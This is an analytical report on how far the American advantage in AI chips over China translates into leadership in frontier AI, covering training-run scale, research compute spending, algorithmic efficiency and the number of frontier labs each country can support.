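If runs grow again, developers will need more chips working together on each one. iXBT's *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026) describes a test in which Nvidia trained a model with two trillion weights on 12,288 of its GB300 chips and reached 13 exaflops. At that speed, pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about nine days, but a run the size of Grok 4 would take almost 15 months. Finishing the larger run in 100 days would take about 55,000 of these chips.

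The chips must also be well connected. No single chip can hold a frontier model, so developers divide the weights among many chips, which have to exchange results at every step. Most recent large models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This saves arithmetic but requires more communication, because a token's data often has to travel to weights on another chip and back. NVIDIA explains that small delays accumulate until adding more chips no longer speeds up training.

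Nvidia links 72 chips in one rack with very fast connections and joins the racks with slower ones. Because traffic between racks is lighter, a developer can spread a run over several buildings, or over several sites if the links between them are fast enough. Microsoft, which trained on 8,192 chips in 128 racks, still described communication and synchronisation delays as potentially major bottlenecks at that scale. But good engineering can keep the losses small. When Nvidia tripled its test cluster from 4,096 chips to 12,288, it kept 98.2% of the ideal speed, according to iXBT.

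Because of these difficulties, weak chips are a greater disadvantage than their FLOP count suggests. Heim, writing for RAND, equated 300,000 Ascend 910Cs with 100,000 B200s, which is close to what peak speed alone implies. Three 910Cs provide about 2.25 H100e, compared with 2.5 for Nvidia's B300. But a cluster with three times as many chips has more connections to manage and more parts that can fail, and Heim noted that Chinese networking could not match Nvidia's. If the larger cluster lost a fifth of its speed to these problems, it would need 375,000 chips to match the B200s.

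China has enough compute for a single run of this size. The 55,000 GB300s equal about 140,000 H100e, or 3% of the 4.6 million H100e that IFP estimated for China in October 2026.

That could change if training runs grow faster than China's supply of chips. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, by October 2026 it would have needed about a fifth of all China's compute for 100 days, not counting experiments. No single lab in China controls close to that share. How much the American lead helps with a single model therefore depends heavily on whether developers go back to doing much larger runs.

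### Diminishing returns

One objection is that extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains. In early 2025, Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that growing evidence suggested that progress through larger pretraining runs was ending. Leading companies had reportedly been disappointed with their latest large models, and some prominent researchers blamed a shortage of training data. Caputo cited an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, while leading models were using around 15 trillion.

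Developers have since found more data. DeepSeek and Microsoft each pretrained their 2026 models on about 33 trillion tokens, and Microsoft used no machine-written text. But the limit is still near. If developers increase model size and data together, a tenfold increase in compute requires about 3.2 times the data, so two more tenfold increases would require over 300 trillion tokens. Much of the available text is also repetitive. Microsoft AI found that extra tokens improve a model little once it has seen the distinct material, and that larger models reach that point sooner.

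Size alone may not be enough to put a model ahead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that xAI had pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspected that it lacked algorithmic improvements other labs were using.

The scaling law predicts diminishing returns, since each equal step down in the removable loss takes ten times as much compute as the last. But small gains on one measure can still be large gains in usefulness. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person, and found that each equal step in capability multiplied that length. By their formula, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 corresponds to tasks about eight times as long. Diminishing returns therefore weaken the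 case for ever larger runs less than the loss figures suggest, though the leader still needs a large multiple of its rival's compute for the lead to make much difference.

### Better algorithms as a substitute for compute

The other objection is that a country with fewer chips can catch up by using better algorithms in place of compute. Algorithms do save a lot of compute. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the American start-up Magic describes matching the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretrained version with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million.

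But such an improvement also makes large runs more productive. An algorithm that doubles efficiency has the same effect as doubling C in the scaling law, whoever uses it. If both countries adopt it, the ratio of their effective compute stays the same. It closes the gap only if the country with less compute has it and the other does not. Magic later used the same recipe with about ten times as much compute and got a lower loss than any public model it tested.

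Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the effects of compute and algorithmic progress. They estimated that between early 2023 and late 2024, algorithmic progress shared by the whole field had the same effect as 7.5 times more compute. Over the same period, the compute of the best-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold. They concluded that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

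In the paper's first period, the best-scoring model was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with an MMLU-Pro score of 30% after adjusting for guessing. In the last period it was GPT-4.5, with 85%. The paper expresses this improvement as a rise of 2.5 in the log odds and breaks it into parts.

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
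| Methods particular to the company | +0.3 |
| Everything else about the model | −1.3 |

The components add up to 2.6 because of rounding. The last row means that GPT-4.5 did much worse than its size would predict.

The 5,000-fold figure is doubtful because it relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. That is eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch knows of, and Epoch expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute rose only about 630-fold and would add about 2.2 instead of 2.9 under the same formula, but it would still be by far the largest factor. Compute also remained the main driver when the paper's analysis was repeated without any of the outside estimates.

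Their data leave out almost all reasoning models and so cannot show how far the conclusion holds after 2024, when reinforcement learning became important. When they added the ten reasoning models they had excluded, frontier progress depended somewhat less on compute.

Algorithms matter much more below the frontier. Across all 809 models, training compute explained only 32% of the differences in scores. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over the period. A country short of chips can therefore reproduce last year's abilities with much less compute, even if it cannot lead.

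The study offers no sign that Chinese labs make up for fewer chips with better methods. Its estimates imply that OpenAI got about 10 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, Anthropic about 9 times, Alibaba's Qwen team about 7 times and DeepSeek 2.3 times. These figures are too uncertain to rank the companies, but they do not suggest a Chinese advantage large enough to offset a sevenfold deficit in compute.

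Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Microsoft AI found that the apparent benefit of a new idea often shrinks as the model gets larger, so a promising result on a small model is weak evidence that the idea will help a large one. It therefore designed a ladder of eight model sizes, from 365 million active weights to about 36 billion, and compared new ideas at several sizes before adopting them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* shows a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where the method that works best with a small compute budget can be the worse one with a large budget.

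## Research compute: experiments and the search for new methods

Microsoft, for example, uses research compute to test ideas on models of increasing size. IFP expects a lead in research compute to give the United States an advantage in exploring new paradigms, meaning new ways to make models capable rather than refinements of current methods. Published figures confirm that labs use most of their development compute for research, but the evidence that more research compute leads to earlier discoveries is weaker.

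### What research compute pays for

A final training run comes at the end of a long search, according to Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), an analysis for Epoch AI. Before that run, developers use compute for experiments at various scales, as well as for generating synthetic training data and training unreleased models.

In a typical small trial, a researcher changes one part of a small model and measures how much compute the model then needs to reach a given loss. Ideas that work are tested on larger models. The last trials, often called derisking runs, prepare for the final training run, where a mistake could waste months on a very large cluster. More compute lets researchers test more ideas, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) pointed out.

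### How much labs spend on it

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI broke the total down using press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors. The reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but the accounts spread the research cost over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which puts actual research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates research from training, so Epoch combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

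Epoch then estimated what OpenAI had paid for the final training runs of the models it released around that time. For the largest, GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges puts its cost at $400 million to $500 million, which is most of Epoch's total of about $500 million. That total is roughly a tenth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute. Even with all three inputs at the top of their ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D compute spending.

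The investor documents included projections for the last months of 2024, but later accounts are consistent with them. The journalist Ed Zitron published OpenAI's audited results in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that these results show total R&D spending, including staff, of $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. Of the 2025 total, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 level.

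Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), published their R&D compute bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those bills with the cost of training the models each company released, allowing for a one-quarter delay between spending and release. They calculated the cost of a training run by dividing its FLOP by the chips' actual speed, then multiplying the resulting hours by the hourly rental price.

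The method gives a wide range of cost estimates. Denain and Wu assumed that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. Under those assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on Nvidia's H800 could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

| Company and period | R&D compute bill | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
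| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | at least $5.9 billion, including internal use of Claude | not published |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video generator, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low because the R&D spending still includes the experiments behind Hailuo.

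The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, since jobs fail and researchers stop to find out why. If chips did useful work half as efficiently in experiments as in final runs, final runs that took 10% of spending would account for 18% of the FLOP, which is still the smaller part.

The newest figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year. At most 27% of that went to serving customers. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models, up from about 51% a year earlier. The filing does not separate final runs from experiments, so it cannot confirm Epoch's figure of a tenth, but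 it does show that research and training took a growing share of compute while Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold.

### From research spending to new methods

Z.ai and OpenAI use about the same share of their R&D compute for final training runs, although Z.ai's models are behind, so the share alone is a poor predictor of who will find the next method. OpenAI's R&D compute bill for 2024, however, was 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's. But Z.ai and MiniMax are start-ups, and larger Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba may spend much more.

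A gap in total compute becomes a larger gap in research compute when labs do final training runs of the same size. IFP estimated a compute ratio of 16 to 1 between the top American and Chinese labs. If an American lab has 16 units and a Chinese lab has 1, and each uses half a unit on its final run, the American lab has 15.5 units left for research and the Chinese lab has 0.5, a ratio of 31 to 1.

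The lead may also reinforce itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that more chips bring better products, which bring in more revenue to spend on research. Anthropic's accounts partly fit this argument, since its research and training compute grew about fivefold in the year its revenue rose sharply. But the company was still losing money, so investors were paying for some of that growth.

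A high research share can help followers too. If nine-tenths of the cost of a new model goes to finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could build a similar model for a fraction of the price. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and evidence from three companies is inconclusive.

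IFP's argument therefore depends on three conditions beyond the spending figures. First, compute must limit what researchers can discover, either because only large trials reveal which ideas are good or because more trials lead to more discoveries. Second, a rival must be unable to compensate with more or better researchers. Third, imitators must take long enough to catch up for the discovery to matter.

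### How large the trials must be

The best evidence against a high threshold comes from the history of pretraining. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware. Barnett counts an H100 as performing about 1,000 trillion operations a second, its speed on 16-bit numbers.

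| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the original experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | under 0.1 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | about 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides a training job's memory among many chips | negligible | about 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central calculation without changing its result | 6 × 10²⁰ | about 2.5 |

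Researchers could have made about half of the 36 innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight H100s. Barnett concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of work.

The figures understate how much compute the innovations took. Published papers seldom report failed experiments, and many ideas are shown to hold up at scale only in later work. Barnett left out reinforcement learning and could not include the unpublished methods of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which run the largest experiments. But with less compute, the researchers could have been more efficient, so they may have used more than they needed.

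The computation used to develop each innovation is also rising. Excluding innovations that needed almost none, it grew about 2.5-fold a year in FLOP (95% range 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

China could easily run one such project. It has the equivalent of several million H100s, and 1,000 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed would finish 10²⁴ FLOP in about 40 days. The US lead would matter for how many projects each country could run. A lab with 100,000 H100s for research could complete about 950 projects of this size a year, and a lab with 10,000 could complete about 95. If most ideas fail, the larger lab will find more of the good ones.

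*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think scale matters more than Barnett's count implies. Earlier researchers estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and could account for less than a 100-fold saving at small scale, even after adding estimates for innovations they didn't test. They then looked for improvements whose benefit grows with compute.

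The Transformer was the largest of these improvements. Before it, many language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350-fold.

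Small experiments also misled OpenAI in 2020, when it advised putting most extra compute into larger models. The advice was wrong partly because it came from small models, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022. The two companies' recipes performed about equally well within the range OpenAI had tested, but at 2023 budgets DeepMind's was 3.7 times as efficient.

Gundlach and colleagues concluded that limits on compute could hinder the discovery of new methods as well as their use, because a valuable idea may look ordinary in a small trial. Their models had at most 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. The Transformer's history also weakens the conclusion. The Google researchers who introduced it trained on a single machine with eight chips, and its advantage was already large enough to see. Small trials were enough to identify the most important architecture of the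 period, but not to show how valuable it would become.

A lab with little compute can come up with a major idea, but it will have more trouble finding out which of its ideas will still work in models a thousand times larger.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

A lab short of chips could hire more people to design better experiments and waste fewer of them. Economists measure how well this works with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it in a standard formula for research effort:

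F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is researchers' work, and γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits overall progress. If σ is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying far more compute per researcher. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that compute and researchers substitute for each other well.

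They then changed one assumption. Experiments may have to grow along with frontier models, so the useful measure might be how many near-frontier experiments a lab can afford. These experiments have become more expensive, even though each FLOP has become cheaper. With this change, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers cannot replace compute at all.

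Neither estimate is reliable. They rest on 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Without direct data on research compute, they assume it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was different but constant, the estimates would be unaffected, but if it changed over time, both could be wrong. The second is especially sensitive to this because the assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments each lab could run.

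The choice between them matters a great deal for a country with fewer chips. Suppose that two labs have equally good staff, that one has a seventh of the other's compute, and that compute and researchers have equal weight in the formula. Suppose also that each lab's chance of making a discovery at any moment is proportional to its research effort. (These assumptions are for illustration.)

| Elasticity σ | Smaller lab's research effort, as a share of the larger lab's | Staff it needs to draw level | Chance that the larger lab makes a discovery first |
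|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 50% | 2.4 times as many | 67% |
| 1 | 38% | 7 times as many | 73% |
| 0.83 | 34% | 25 times as many | 74% |
| 0 | 14% | no number is enough | 88% |

The lab with seven times the compute is more likely to be first in every row, but the smaller lab would still be first between an eighth and a third of the time. The value 0.83 matches an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where an unlimited supply of researchers speeds up progress only about 30-fold. With equal weights, the formula gives the same ceiling for unlimited compute with a fixed staff. A country with many chips therefore also needs enough good researchers to use them.

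China might be able to supply 2.4 times as many researchers, but not 25 times as many. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. But not all of that talent works for Chinese labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Junior researchers also earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

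Spending patterns suggest that compute is a more pressing need than staff. In ordinary R&D, labour accounts for about 70% of costs, according to American data in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AI start-ups spend more on compute than on staff. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on its whole staff, and in the first half of the year Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million respectively, by Epoch AI's count. These budgets show that the companies find compute worth its price, but not how well extra people would replace it.

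Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their results. No lab has published such a test, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still says only that experimental compute "could bottleneck AI progress". The answer will matter more as AI agents take over research work, because the size of a lab's research workforce will then also depend on its chips. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

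### Reasoning models: a new paradigm and its followers

Reasoning models are the clearest recent example of a new paradigm. OpenAI trained the first, o1, with large-scale reinforcement learning and released a preview in September 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost more to run.

OpenAI made the discovery in a year when it spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, most of it on work other than final training runs. This is what we would expect if IFP's argument is right. Epoch AI adds that other major advances, including modern Transformer-based language models and scaling laws, came from OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute.

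But such companies also employ many of the best-paid researchers, so their record can't be used to separate the effect of chips from that of talent. Google, the company with the most chips, also did not get there first, although it uses its chips for search, advertising and cloud customers too. Above some level of computing power, which ideas a lab pursues may matter more than how many it can test.

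The successful training run for o1 was probably not very large. In its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that turning a base model into a reasoning model took 1% to 30% of the base model's training compute. It estimated that GPT-4o, the presumed base for o1, took 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the reasoning step would have taken 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The top of that range is only a little more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute the earlier failed attempts used.

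DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after the o1 preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. By these estimates, R1 used about a tenth as much compute, although much of the difference comes from the base models.

Four months is very fast, since a follower might need three months for the new training run alone, plus time to work out the method. DeepSeek had probably begun similar work before o1 appeared, and OpenAI's success would have shown it that the approach was worth a serious effort. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once one had shown it was possible. It also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months.

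A new paradigm may be easiest to copy early on, so a compute lead may give the least protection then, even if it helped produce the discovery. OpenAI's first reasoning models needed little reinforcement learning, so a lab with a tenth of the compute could take the same step. Once developers start multiplying the amount of reinforcement learning, labs with more compute can go further.

Future discoveries may be harder to copy. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a frontier company may be able to keep innovations from spreading because they depend on private data, secret algorithms, or its own combination of models and hardware. Mertens and colleagues' estimates for 2023 and 2024 suggest that shared methods have mattered more than private ones so far.

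### Efficiency born of scarcity

Some analysts think a shortage of chips makes Chinese labs better at research by forcing them to find methods that save compute. There is good evidence that the shortage changes what they work on. Chan testified that efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese labs than at American ones, largely out of necessity.

DeepSeek's work on *attention* is a leading example. Attention is the part of a Transformer that compares each token with the earlier ones to determine which are relevant. In the standard version, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long requires a hundred times as many. DeepSeek Sparse Attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Z.ai has adopted the method, and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has built a different efficient design that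 can handle up to a million tokens.

Chinese labs have also relied heavily on mixtures of experts and on low-precision numbers. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking uses 4-bit numbers, which need a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek developed GRPO, which scores several answers to the same question against one another and so avoids training a separate model to judge them.

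Scarce compute may also encourage labs to take more risks. A lab with very large training runs has more to lose if an untested method fails, so it may prefer a proven one. Epoch AI accepts this argument but doubts that labs with little compute innovate faster overall, because they can run fewer of the experiments that show whether a method scales.

Richer labs can also adopt the same methods. Chinese companies publish many of their models and technical reports, so an American lab can read how DeepSeek saved compute and do the same in a larger run. Once both sides use a method, the richer lab's relative advantage returns to what it was. Chan notes that American labs and chipmakers are already moving towards 4-bit formats. Chinese labs are slower to adopt methods from closed American labs, because they have to reconstruct them from rumours, published hints and the behaviour of the finished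 model.

When a method's benefit grows with scale, as the Transformer's did, the lab with the most compute gains the most from it, even if a lab with less compute invented it.

A lab with more compute would gain little from copying methods that help only small training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Such algorithms could help a country with fewer chips reach a given level of ability sooner and more cheaply, but a country that relied on them would still lack a way to use much more compute if it later acquired the chips.

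## How many frontier labs a country can host

The more compute each leading company needs, the fewer such companies a country can support with its chips. IFP concluded in October 2025 that the United States could host far more frontier AI companies than China. In December, IFP extended the claim to "more and better-resourced" companies, including the cloud providers that rent out chips. The claim holds for companies at the frontier, because China's whole stock of chips would supply only one or two labs as large as the biggest American ones. But China has at least seven serious developers, most about half a year behind, so following closely takes much less compute than leading.

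### How much compute the leading labs use

Epoch AI estimated how much compute the five largest American developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The table's last column divides China's total compute by each lab's. ChinaTalk estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100e, including about 1 million rented abroad.

| Lab | Compute in December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | Labs of this size that China's stock could supply |
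|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.6 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 2.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 2.8 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4.6 |

Labs rarely publish how many chips they use, but OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia sold. It also works backwards from OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and gets almost the same answer, 1.64 million H100e.

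The Anthropic figure is less certain because it starts from a memo to investors by OpenAI, a competitor, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. But Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, alone had about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rents many other chips from Amazon and Google. The estimates for Google and Meta have wide ranges because both companies also use AI chips to rank content and choose advertisements.

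The five labs together had about 6.1 million H100e. Chip designers had sold about 20 million worldwide by then, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. On those estimates, OpenAI had 11% to 15% of the world's working compute and the five labs together had 38% to 51%. Epoch concluded that the five probably had less than half. The rest goes to smaller developers, companies that run openly available models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

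### How many such labs China could supply

China's chip stock would support one lab of OpenAI's size, or two of Anthropic's size, if every chip went to AI labs. In practice, many would go to other uses. The five American labs' compute equals about 43% of the chips in the United States. The same share of China's stock would be 1.2 million H100e, enough for one lab of Anthropic's size.

This limit has tightened quickly. OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. The 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate would supply 27 labs the size of OpenAI at the end of 2023, or seven of its size a year later. Frontier labs have been quadrupling their compute each year, while IFP expects China's total to less than double in 2027.

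In May 2026 Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to quadruple their compute again that year. If they do, OpenAI will have about 7 million H100e and Anthropic almost 5 million by the end of December, each more than the 4.6 million that IFP estimated for all of China in October. Consistent with the forecast, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compared with about $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025.

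### What several labs give a country

A country with several labs can pursue several research strategies at once. OpenAI found the reasoning approach first, although Google had more chips. Anthropic focused on programming, which later became one of the most valuable uses of AI. A single national lab might have picked either direction but would have had less reason to pursue both fully.

Having several labs also protects a country when one of them falls behind, which has happened repeatedly in the United States. In May 2026, Google DeepMind appeared to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding agents, even though it could draw on the compute of a far larger company. Meta's lab had almost as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Meta was still spending heavily to catch up and had offered top researchers enormous pay packages. Anthropic's revenue was a small fraction of OpenAI's in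 2024 but had nearly caught up by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number*.

The American rental market helps compute move to the labs that can use it best. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. Anthropic's compute grew from about 209,000 H100e to 1.19 million in a year, mostly through renting from Amazon and from Google, whose own lab competes with it. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. xAI had installed those chips for its own models. If xAI had been the only American lab, it would have had no domestic competitor to rent them to.

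This protection is weaker against problems that hit every lab at once. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, packages nearly all American AI chips, and the labs use broadly similar methods. A war over Taiwan, or a flaw in those methods, would affect all five labs.

Having several frontier labs gives researchers more choice of employer and helps a country keep them. Someone who is unhappy at Meta can move to OpenAI without leaving the country, and often without leaving the city. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that about 85% of job postings at leading American labs were in San Francisco. Chinese postings were more spread out, with 63% listing Beijing and many others listing Hangzhou or Shanghai. China also has several employers, but its researchers have fewer chips to work with. A Shanghai investor told Hindustan Times that top engineers might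 take other jobs or go abroad if they cannot get computing power.

Successful labs use their revenue to buy more compute. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached an annual rate of $105 billion by August 2026, more than three times its level at the start of the year.

A government also has legal power over the developers in its territory. In mid-2026 US officials briefly cut off access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models for some users abroad and for foreign nationals (Gordon 2026, *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, Fortune). The US government has no such power over a model developed in Beijing. But using this power can help foreign competitors. Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model days later, saying that frontier AI should not be subject to withdrawal, and has been courting governments that want AI under their own control. GLM-5.2's weights are free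 to download, so no government can easily withdraw them.

### Why China has seven developers anyway

If every frontier lab needed as much compute as Anthropic, China would have one or two. It has at least seven serious developers: three technology giants (Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent) and four start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax). Meituan, best known for food delivery, also released a model with 1.6 trillion weights in 2026 and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese chips. Fong counted nine Chinese companies that released ten new models within 70 days in *China’s AI boom triggers global tech realignment*.

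When the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, its own tests put the model among the world's top three, and one independent ranking from Arena.AI put it first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese lab to come so close for at least another six months.

The gap is wider on other measures. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 53 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. Epoch found in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best openly available model at cybersecurity tasks, was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

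Whether China has seven frontier labs or none therefore depends on the definition. Epoch AI counted a model as near the largest training run if it used more than a tenth as much compute, and found only three such models in the median year. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold after its release was about 5 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek used about a fifth of that to pretrain V4-Pro. The model's later training would have to use about four times as much compute as its pretraining for the total to reach the threshold.

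The start-ups' accounts show how little compute they had. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, a chart of Epoch's data, gives their compute bills for research and inference. Z.ai paid about $190 million in the first half of 2025 and MiniMax about $180 million in the first nine months. At $1.95 per H100-hour, Epoch's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, those bills would rent about 22,000 chips for Z.ai and 14,000 for MiniMax. The same price turns Anthropic's 2025 bill into about 400,000 chips on average over the year, or 18 to 28 times as many. (Prices in China may differ, and all three companies have grown since.)

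Less is known about the Chinese giants. ChinaTalk estimates that dedicated Chinese training clusters total 128,000 H100e, assuming five major labs, ten mid-sized ones and five state or military developers. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and the rest for inference, which would put its research and development compute at around 870,000 H100e at the end of the year. The ChinaTalk figure is rough and was probably too low by late 2026, but it would have to be several times too low for all the Chinese labs combined to match OpenAI.

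Followers need little compute because they can reuse proven methods and distil stronger models, so China can support many developers. An American company could follow with just as little compute. A large compute lead therefore does more to explain which companies can go first than how many followers a country has.

### Whether the Chinese labs can last

Most of the Chinese start-ups lose money. In the first half of 2025 Z.ai lost 2.36 billion yuan, about 12 times its revenue of 191 million yuan, according to Caixin Global's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). Its revenue for the whole year was $106 million. Investors still valued the company at more than $127 billion at times in 2026, but the launch of Kimi K3 then cut its share price by 40% in two days.

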